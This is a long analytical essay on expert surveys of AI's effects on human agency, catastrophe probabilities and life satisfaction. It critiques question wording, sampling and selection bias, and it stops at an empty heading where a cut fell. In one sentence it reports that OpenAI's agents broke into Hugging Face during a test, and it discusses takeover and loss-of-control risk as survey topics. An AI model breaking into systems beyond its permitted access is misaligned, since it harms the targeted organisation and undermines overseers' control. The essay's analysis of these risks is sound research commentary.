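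Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thought in 2022 that there was little to fear. He argued that people will be able to override most automated decisions, and that companies won't be able to sell systems that fail to improve people's lives. The second argument is convincing for harms that customers notice quickly, but less so for a skill that fades over ten years, because a product can be worth buying every month and still leave its owner less capable at the end. Jeremy Foote, who studies online communities, had a better reason for hope. He argued that people are very inventive about finding new ways to exercise agency, so they may give up some kinds of decision and take on others. For example, someone who lets software do her taxes might spend the time running a neighbourhood group.

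People can also lose agency without choosing to. A bank's software may refuse someone a loan without explanation, for example. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that many experts expect AI to make such decisions in hiring, lending, law and medicine, in ways that people can't properly contest. But a rejected applicant in 1990 had little control over the bank manager's decision either. AI reduces applicants' agency only to the extent that they have less control over its decisions than over the manager's, and none of these surveys measured that difference.

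### The series from 2018 to 2026

In 2014 the Elon and Pew researchers asked experts whether AI and automation would destroy more jobs than they created, and the answers split almost evenly. Four years later, for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018), they asked 979 experts about agency and whether most people would be better off in 2030. 63% expected that they would be, and 37% did not.

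Respondents could answer either that AI would empower people and leave most of them better off, or that it would reduce autonomy and agency so much that most would not be better off. Neither answer clearly fit someone who expected people to have less control over their lives but still be better off. Greg Shannon, a chief scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the long-run ratio of better to worse at two to one, but also predicted that some people would cede their agency to AI much as addicts lose theirs to opioids. The 63% may therefore include many people who foresaw a loss of agency.

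Press coverage also made the 37% sound gloomier than they were. "Not better off" includes people who expected life to stay about the same, but Kelleher (2018), in *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, presented it as a prediction of decline.

Pew Research Center canvassed 540 experts in the summer of 2022 for *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) and dropped the question of whether people would be better off. Respondents had to choose whether or not, by 2035, AI systems would be designed to let people "easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the respondents, 56% said they would not and 44% said they would.

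This question is about design, which is only part of agency. One respondent noted in a blog post, also called *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), that the question could be about whether some technology will let people stay in control or whether most technology will. The respondent expected such technology to exist but doubted that people would use it. Someone with that view could reasonably have answered yes or no. Others might have answered no without being worried, since few airline passengers want easy control over the autopilot.

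For the 2026 report on resilience, 386 experts answered at least one question between December 2025 and February 2026. Asked about AI's role in daily life, 82% expected it to grow significantly within ten years, and 56% expected that when it did, AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That phrase covers both a weather app and a machine that sets prison sentences, so the 56% can't be read as a forecast that people will lose control.

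Of the experts, 31% thought that most people would be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's influence over their lives, 32% thought the opposite, and 33% expected equal satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Many wrote that people would passively accept AI's influence. If they are right, a future survey of life satisfaction could miss much of the loss of agency that they fear.

The surveys can't show whether experts became more pessimistic between 2018 and 2025, because the researchers changed both the question and the list of people invited. Answers were 63% positive in 2018 and 56% negative in 2022, and negative answers led positive ones by 15 points in 2025. An expert who never changed her mind could have answered "better off" in 2018, "not in control" in 2022 and "more negative" in 2025.

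### What invited experts and their essays can show

Rainie and Anderson describe their canvassings as nonscientific. The invitation list for *Being Human in 2035* grew out of earlier studies, including one that collected early 1990s predictions about the internet, and the researchers added more than 1,000 names in the last four months of 2024. Invitees could also share the link. Unlike Pew Research Center's survey of conference speakers and authors, the canvassing had no defined population of "experts" for its respondents to represent, so no one can calculate how unrepresentative they were.

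On agency, pessimistic answers outnumbered hopeful ones by only about 38, roughly 112 (44%) to 74 (29%) out of about 255. That many more hopeful replies from the roughly 1,700 invitees who didn't answer would have produced a tie. Erasing the much larger pessimistic lead on social and emotional intelligence would have taken more than 90. Comparisons between traits are more reliable than the result for any one trait, because largely the same people answered each question and a general tendency toward pessimism would affect all twelve answers.

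Perhaps few respondents have built AI systems. Of the 342 people in the 2022 canvassing who named their main area of interest, 37% were professors or teachers, 15% were futurists or consultants, and only 7% were technology developers or administrators. Expertise in sociology or education is arguably more relevant to human agency than expertise in training models, but many respondents write and speak about technology's effects for a living and may notice problems more readily than other people do.

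The essays describe how people could lose agency in enough detail for someone to test, but the number of essays that mention a danger is a poor measure of how likely experts think it is. The 2025 prompt asked about people's "deepening partnership with and dependence upon AI", which presupposes dependence. The 2026 prompt invited writers to name new vulnerabilities and the coping strategies people would need. Both prompts also mentioned possible benefits, but they gave writers with a warning more to say than writers who expected things to go fine.

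In 2025, the essays were evidently gloomier than the multiple-choice answers. More experts expected AI to improve curiosity and the capacity to learn (42%) than to harm them (29%), yet very few essay writers said curiosity would grow stronger. This matters for the 2026 report, in which Anderson and Rainie ranked the loss of agency as experts' greatest worry based on the essays, with some help from LLMs in picking out themes. In the 2025 multiple-choice answers, six of the twelve traits drew a larger share of negative answers than agency did.

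## AI researchers' probabilities for very good and very bad outcomes

Probabilities show how likely experts think the worst outcomes are, which a ranking of worries can't. AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers for such probabilities since 2016 in a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the group, and her colleagues ask people who have recently published at leading research venues nearly the same questions each time. They drew on two venues in 2022 and six from 2023 onwards. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each wave.

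| Fieldwork | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Median probability of the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% ("extremely bad") |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% ("extremely bad") |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% ("extremely bad"), 5% (extinction or disempowerment) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) |

The newest figures in the series, from the December 2024 wave, were 21 months old when they came out in September 2026.

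### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

Respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Müller and Bostrom used almost the same format but defined HLMI as a much less capable machine.

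*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median probabilities from the first wave of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80%, though each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. Each median is calculated separately, so adding the two medians for good outcomes doesn't give the probability of a good outcome.

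The mean probabilities for the five outcomes add up to 100%. In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, which left 91% for the other four. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given an existential catastrophe a mean probability of 18%, twice as high, but about four in ten of them were recruited from conferences on AGI.

Grace and colleagues also used the five answers to identify "net optimists", respondents who gave good outcomes more total probability than bad ones. In 2023, 68% of respondents were net optimists. A net optimist can still give extremely bad outcomes a substantial probability. Suppose a researcher gives 10% to extremely good outcomes, 45% to on balance good, 10% to neutral, 5% to on balance bad and 30% to extremely bad, meaning something like extinction. She counts as a net optimist, by 55% to 35%.

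Few real respondents were this torn, but many were somewhat torn. Net optimists made up 68% of the sample, and 48% of them, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. AI Impacts wrote in its summary that there were few confident optimists or pessimists, which seems right.

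### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

The survey also has three more direct questions about catastrophe, all using the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One has no time limit, one covers the next 100 years, and one covers only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Each respondent answers the five-outcome question and one of these three.

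One complaint about this design is that the headline number comes from only part of the sample. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace replied that everyone who finished the survey had judged extinction-like outcomes in two ways, and that the four wordings produced similar results. In 2023 the median was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. These points adequately address the complaint about sample size.

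The 10% median came from the question about losing control of AI, which is only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe (people could also use it to make a plague). The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but respondents as a group rated it higher. None of them contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to picture.

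The means differ more than the medians. In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, and the mean for extinction or disempowerment with no time limit was 16.2%. One might expect the "extremely bad" figure to be higher, because respondents to that question had to assume that HLMI would exist. Perhaps some of them saw disempowerment as only "on balance bad", or even as neutral. Or perhaps people assign a catastrophe a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone. Grace's claim that the finding is robust across questions holds for the medians but not for the means.

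When a question combines extinction and disempowerment, the answers don't show which of the two respondents fear. The difference matters a great deal for a forecast about human flourishing, since people who lived comfortably but depended on machines could still score well on health, wealth and life satisfaction. The word "similarly" also makes respondents decide whether a powerless but pleasant life is as bad as extinction, so two people with identical expectations about the future could give different probabilities because their values differ.

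Nobody can consistently give extinction alone a higher probability than extinction or disempowerment, so the researchers' median for extinction was at most 10% in the latest wave and could have been far lower.

People who quote the survey tend to omit the second half of the phrase. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, described the researchers' median view as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". Reports of individual researchers' views can also blur this distinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) has extinction in its title, but it quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which might lead to extinction but is not the same prediction.

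### The December 2024 wave

For the latest wave of its survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at one of the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median probability given for human extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

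The median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51% of respondents answer 5% or less and 49% answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two in every hundred respondents then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10% and the mean rises by a tenth of a percentage point. A similarly small shift could change the latest median, because when AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to all three wordings, 51% were at least 10%. The doubling is therefore only weak evidence of a large increase in researchers' worry, and the mean suggests a slight one.

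A quarter of the respondents account for most of the average. The mean of the pooled answers was 18.2%, and 26% of people answered 25% or higher. If the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% in the middle averaged 13%, then the top quarter must have averaged about 52%. On those assumptions, the mean combines a large group who think catastrophe is improbable with a smaller group who think it is about as likely as not, and very few people gave an answer close to the mean.

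The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should be developed. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share wanting a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% between the two waves. They agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

The researchers' most common worries about the next thirty years involved misinformation and political control. Of those surveyed, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were as concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, but only 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. These are percentages of researchers who find a scenario worrying, so they can't be compared with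 the 18.3%. They do suggest that many researchers would see a loss of agency or standing as a problem even if it fell far short of extinction.

AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, before nearly all the events that alarmed people in 2026. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test a year and a half after the survey. Respondents may now give quite different probabilities, higher or lower.

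### A 56-year difference in the date

Respondents in the latest wave gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations by 2098. This 56-year gap is smaller than the 69-year gap in the 2023 results but just as hard to explain.

Grace and colleagues looked for reasons in the 2023 questionnaire. Only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others, who were asked about occupations, first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make people notice obstacles. Some respondents might also have predicted when employers would actually replace everybody, although they were instructed to think about feasibility.

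A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance of HLMI by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. AI Impacts averages the two kinds of answer because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

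These differences can affect forecasts of harm. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2042 imagines a government and a safety field with less than two decades to prepare, while one who expects it in the 2090s can assume that others will have dealt with the risks by then. And if asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" can move a date by half a century, there is no reason to believe that probabilities of catastrophe, about which researchers know less, are any steadier.

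There is also some evidence that the forecast dates were too late. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. In 2026, the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Those questions may be easier than the Millennium Prize problems, so this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it makes the later dates harder to believe. It doesn't show whether respondents were too calm or too worried about the consequences.

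### Framing, funding and selection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear an AI apocalypse, and argued that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

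He is at least partly right. Someone who has never thought about AI causing extinction, when asked for the chance of it in a serious-looking survey, will probably not answer zero, which sounds closed-minded, when 5% sounds modest. Grace's reply that four wordings gave similar medians doesn't fully answer the objection, because all four mention extinction and so can't show what respondents would have said without that prompt. The four wordings also don't test the effect of seeing the odds of other rare events, after which college graduates in the experiment mentioned earlier gave far lower estimates.

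The objection applies less to the five-outcome question than to the others, because it has as many good outcomes as bad ones, ranging from flourishing to extinction. The median probability for "extremely bad" was still 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. However, a survey by Zhang and colleagues with a similar question found a median of 2%, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

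Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 respondents in which only 3% raised existential risk when asked an open question about their worries. A larger group expressed worries about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human intentions. More than 3% may take extinction seriously, because a researcher can think it has a meaningful chance of happening and still name a more immediate worry. The open question measures what is on researchers' minds, whereas AI Impacts asks them for the probability of a particular outcome. Most researchers probably don't spend much time thinking about extinction, so the probabilities they give for it are likely to be rough.

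Funding is a weaker reason for doubt. AI Impacts has taken money from donors who worry about AI risk and may well prefer a survey about catastrophe to one about cheaper medicine. This could affect which questions are asked, which adds a little to Dietterich's objection, but it is much harder to see how it could change the answers. AI Impacts has published its questions, a reanalysis of the 2023 results and the code for that reanalysis, so critics can check the arithmetic. If they dislike the wording, they can run a different survey, as the British researchers did.

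Selection bias is a more serious problem, and Dietterich's refusal shows how it could arise. Hubert Dreyfus likewise refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. If people who find the questions silly read them and leave, the remaining sample will be more worried than the field. In the journal version of their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits that can be looked up for people who never replied, but it doesn't show whether those people were less worried than the ones who did.

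The odds calculation used for the Pew Research Center survey works here too. In the latest wave, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share among everyone invited was about 34%, and the median was below 10%. For the true share to be as low as one in ten, they would need to have been about nine times as likely to reply. So a very slight difference in willingness to answer could lower the median of 10%, but the finding that a sizeable minority of published AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe is much less sensitive to such differences.

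The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the six venues. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers acknowledge this. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Some of the most alarming public statements of 2026 came from company staff, but in Pew Research Center's survey, experts at private companies were slightly more hopeful than those at universities.

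### Safety leaders and other experts

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey connected with the Summit on Existential Security and agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe was 25%, compared with 10% for extinction or disempowerment among the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey.

One explanation is that the safety leaders know more about the subject, having spent years on arguments that a typical author of a machine learning paper may never have read. The other is that people who find those arguments unconvincing don't become leaders in AI safety. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away will work on something else, and someone worried about biased hiring software would more likely call herself an AI ethicist and skip a summit on existential security. Both explanations are surely partly true.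 This kind of selection occurs in every field that people enter because they believe in it. Because the 25% comes from specialists who were already worried, we can't infer from it how many people would reach the same figure if they studied the arguments from scratch.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. AI Impacts combined the same two outcomes but set no deadline. Omni's summary of the answers, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest figures, between 60% and 80%. Other respondents thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some refused to give an estimate because too little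 is known.

Average probabilities include only researchers who were willing to give a number, so they leave out those who have no idea. In a field where many people think such numbers are meaningless, the published mean describes only the views of those who disagree.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an MIT AI Risk Initiative report in which more than 270 experts put a 10% chance on catastrophic harm from AI within five years if companies and governments add no further safeguards. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial threshold is fairly low, since a single hurricane can cost that much. NDTV rightly presents this as less alarming than a 10% chance of extinction, which would be far worse.

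### The probabilities of September 2026

Several prominent researchers publicly stated their probabilities in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Journalists call such estimates "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean something less severe, such as the collapse of civilization, and that there is no scientific method for calculating the odds.

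Evan Hubinger supported Coxon and put the probability of extinction above 10%. The L.A. Times summary gives the time frame for this estimate as "this decade", which would leave about four years, but the article gives it as "within the next decade", which would leave ten.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as adding that nobody knows how to estimate it. NDTV reported that there is a 10% chance, which is a stronger claim than Hinton's. He was saying that he had no grounds for calling 10% too high or too low, and he might have said the same of 5% or 20%. His general reason for concern was that humans have never before created beings that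 may soon be smarter than they are.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die" because people develop AI smarter than humans.

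Other prominent people avoid percentages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped popularize the fear of superintelligence, argues that everyone will die if companies build it with present methods. Yann LeCun thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, but he does worry about people losing agency. TVW quotes him as calling centralized control of AI the biggest danger, because AI will stand between people and all their information.

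| Who | Probability | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents (median) | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | None stated |
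| MIT AI Risk Initiative's experts | 10% | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years |
| Three Chalmers professors | 60–80% | Extinction or similar loss of control | 2050 |

The answer is often 10%, even though the events in the table range from a very expensive accident to the death of every human being, and the periods range from five years to forever. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the chance of it causing $100 billion in losses over the same decade would have to be much higher than 10%. Each person's estimates may be consistent, but together the figures suggest that many experts say "10%" when they mean that something is unlikely but must be taken seriously. The figures are therefore a poor basis for fine comparisons, and they don't show, for example, that Hinton and the typical AI Impacts respondent agree.

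A 10% risk within ten years is a much more frightening forecast than a 10% risk over all future time. If the risk were 10% in every decade, it would add up to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The risk might not stay constant, though, and later decades may well be safer if humanity gets through the first decade of superhuman AI.

These figures also come from a narrow group of people. Nanda and Irving both appear in interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It found people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Researchers who think the risk is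 very low, such as one in ten thousand, have little reason to give interviews about it, and newspapers have little reason to publish their estimates.

The employees who resigned from AI companies, and those who call for their own employers to slow down, don't fit the common suspicion that these companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful or to attract rules that would burden smaller rivals. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of the interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Nanda says he stays only because he believes his work reduces the risk, which could be true, though a self-serving employee could say the same.

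These statements are good evidence that some well-informed people are sincerely frightened, but they help little in estimating the size of the risk. The arguments behind them, such as that machines would gain power in order to carry out their goals, would fit a 2% or 40% chance about as well as a 10% chance.

### The survey reported in November 2026

Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The figures match a survey by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October, about a month after Coxon's resignation. According to a French account, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, almost 40% favoured slowing down and 15.7% favoured a temporary pause.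 These add up to more than half, but "stop" overstates support for a temporary pause. A quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

Cybernews's respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that weren't peer-reviewed. AI Impacts applies a stricter standard. Playtech's Romanian account, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a very good or fairly good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Those percentages represent 50, 20 and 10 of the 103 respondents. Even if Cybernews had sampled at random, the 48.5% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

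It isn't safe to conclude that these researchers are less hopeful than those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where 68% were net optimists, because the two surveys measured optimism differently. AI Impacts classified people by the probabilities they gave, so someone leaning very slightly towards good counted as an optimist. Cybernews asked people to describe the effect they expected, and about 22% chose neither good nor bad. Among the rest, 50 expected a good effect and 30 a bad one, or 63% to 37%.

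The two surveys' results on catastrophe are fairly close. Just over 40% of Cybernews' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two groups were considering different events over different periods.

The most alarming result in the press coverage was that nearly two-thirds of respondents found a major risk to humanity within five years plausible. Only 30.4% called the risk very plausible, and the forecast was conditional on AI being capable of improving itself. About a quarter of respondents believed that such AI already existed. The rest were judging the risk from AI that might not arrive within the five years.

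When asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose malicious use by people, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Another 28.2% chose effects on society, including economic upheaval, weaker institutions and the concentration of power in a few companies. Both ranked ahead of AI pursuing goals its makers never intended. The second answer is close to a forecast that people will lose standing, but choosing it as the main danger doesn't show how likely respondents thought it was.

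The 9.7% figure is the share of respondents who expected an extremely negative effect, so it can't be compared directly with the 9% mean probability in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

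## Forecasts of life satisfaction, health and catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks panelists to forecast figures that someone will eventually be able to look up, such as American life expectancy or the number of deaths from malaria. It does this because nobody can check whether AI turned out "extremely good" for humanity when people disagree about what counts. In the early summer of 2026, the institute asked panelists about catastrophes, and a week later it began asking them about AI's possible benefits.

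The panel has three groups: experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three survey waves. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute sought out prominent experts whom policymakers might consult. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government. The members of the public had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier online studies, so they are probably less typical of Americans than Pew Research Center's panel, even though the institute weights their answers by age, income, party and other traits.

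The experts who joined were not representative of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. The institute defined this group broadly, to include anyone who works on AI safety. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. That is reassuring, though company employees who joined may still think differently from colleagues who didn't.

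LEAP rewards accuracy on questions that will be settled soon, which gives people a reason to think carefully, but such rewards are impractical for forecasts about 2100. LEAP also asks the same people again over time, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel has a short record so far, and AI test scores rose faster than most panelists expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

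### Slow and rapid progress

For many questions, panelists give one forecast that assumes slow AI progress by the end of 2030 and another that assumes rapid progress. The institute described each scenario in about a page. An ability counts only if an AI system is about as reliable as human professionals were in 2025 and costs no more than they would be paid for the same time.

In Murphy and colleagues' rapid scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. No freelance programmer, paralegal or call-centre worker can outperform it. One AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, adapt it into a film and negotiate both contracts, while others run the publishing house with the skill of a very competent chief executive. A robot can clean up in any kitchen and fix a leaking pipe it finds while doing the dishes. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can book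 a family holiday or do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard scientific problems.

The rapid-progress scenario describes AI that is very close to AGI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI by name, it defined the term as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The rapid scenario sets a stricter cost limit and includes robots, but it is less complete because it gives examples of what AI can do instead of covering every office job. Forecasters who take it seriously still have to imagine something most people would call AGI arriving by 2030.

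Forecasts that assume rapid progress describe a future that most of the forecasters think unlikely. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a midpoint estimate of 2050 if that happens. In a separate study with similar scenarios, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, AI experts 16%, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

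Even the slow scenario includes AI, so the gap between the two forecasts measures the difference between more AI and less. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even this scenario describes AGI or something close to it, but the AI in it solves hard problems too rarely for that. The gap may also reflect other differences, because a panelist told to assume rapid progress might picture weaker regulation or a fiercer race with China, and some of the extra risk she predicts would come from those.

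### Longer lives and faster growth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the survey wave on benefits, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The median expert expects US life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. These figures are "period" life expectancies, meaning how long a newborn would live on average if that year's death rates never changed.

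An extra ten years of life is an enormous benefit, but a life expectancy of 95 is modest for a world that has had superhuman medical researchers since 2030. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. The median forecast for the next 77 years is a rise of 16 years with rapid AI progress and 6 with slow progress. So the median expert seems to think that Americans would gain years slightly faster than they did in the era of antibiotics and heart surgery if AI progress is rapid, and about half as fast as they did then if it is slow. Many panelists also thought that people with high incomes would gain more years than others.

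Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 500,000 people a year in 2050 under rapid AI progress and 1.65 million under slow progress. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but with a smaller difference between the scenarios. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these diseases deadly. Several replied, in effect, that AI could reduce that poverty.

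The median expert forecasts that advanced economies will grow by 5% in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in 14 years at 5%. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10%. Developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert expects them to grow by close to 6% under rapid progress, about as fast as they grew in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that robots would bring factories back to rich countries and close off the usual way for poor countries to become richer.

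Economists in the separate study were more cautious about growth and expected the gains to go to few people. They predicted that if progress is rapid, US growth would be 3.5% by 2050, the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80% of the wealth, and only 55% of adults would be in the labour force, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

### Why they expect life satisfaction to stay flat

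The life satisfaction forecast uses a Gallup World Poll question called the Cantril ladder. People picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and say which step they are on. The world average was 5.44 in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most groups' median forecasts rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whether AI progress is slow or rapid, and that no group's median exceeds 6.1 in any scenario. The average would reach 5.6 if about one person in six moved up a single step.

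This forecast of almost no change doesn't support the claim that AGI will make people's lives worse, but it also conflicts with the idea that AGI will make people much happier, at least by 2040.

The forecasts of life satisfaction stop at 2040, ten years after the assumed period of rapid progress ends, while those for disease and growth are for 2050 and those for longer life are for 2100. Most of the extra years of life would come after 2040. "Health and wealth without happiness" may be right, but it compares gains by 2050 and 2100 with satisfaction in 2040.

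Forecasters mostly pointed to the past. The world average has barely moved in over a decade, and the 2008 financial crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and recent inflation did little to shift it. This stability is a good reason to predict that the score will stay where it is. But the pandemic killed millions and kept billions at home, so the stability is also a reason to suspect that the score would not move much even if people's lives changed a lot.

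Those who expected a flat or falling score also argued that few people would share in the wealth and that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". Someone with this view might predict a median of 5.5 because she expects large gains in health and large losses in meaning to cancel out, while another person might predict the same median because he expects AI to change very little.

The ladder may also miss real improvements. The top step is the best life someone can imagine for themselves, and people's idea of that could rise as fast as their living standards. A healthy 90-year-old might put herself on step 6 because she has a neighbour who is still healthy at 110. People also use such scales differently. The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative* cites research in which asking people extra questions with known answers, and having them rate invented lives, reduced the resulting bias by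 30% to 50%, though it is unclear how well this would work elsewhere.

The ladder also doesn't measure how long people live. *Total lifetime wellbeing* (2026) points out that two countries can have the same score even if people in one live much longer. Suppose an American rates every year of her life 6 out of 10. Her ratings add up to 510 points if she lives 85 years and 570 if she lives 95. The longer life gives her 12% more years at the same level of satisfaction, but the average score doesn't change.

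### Catastrophe and authoritarian rule

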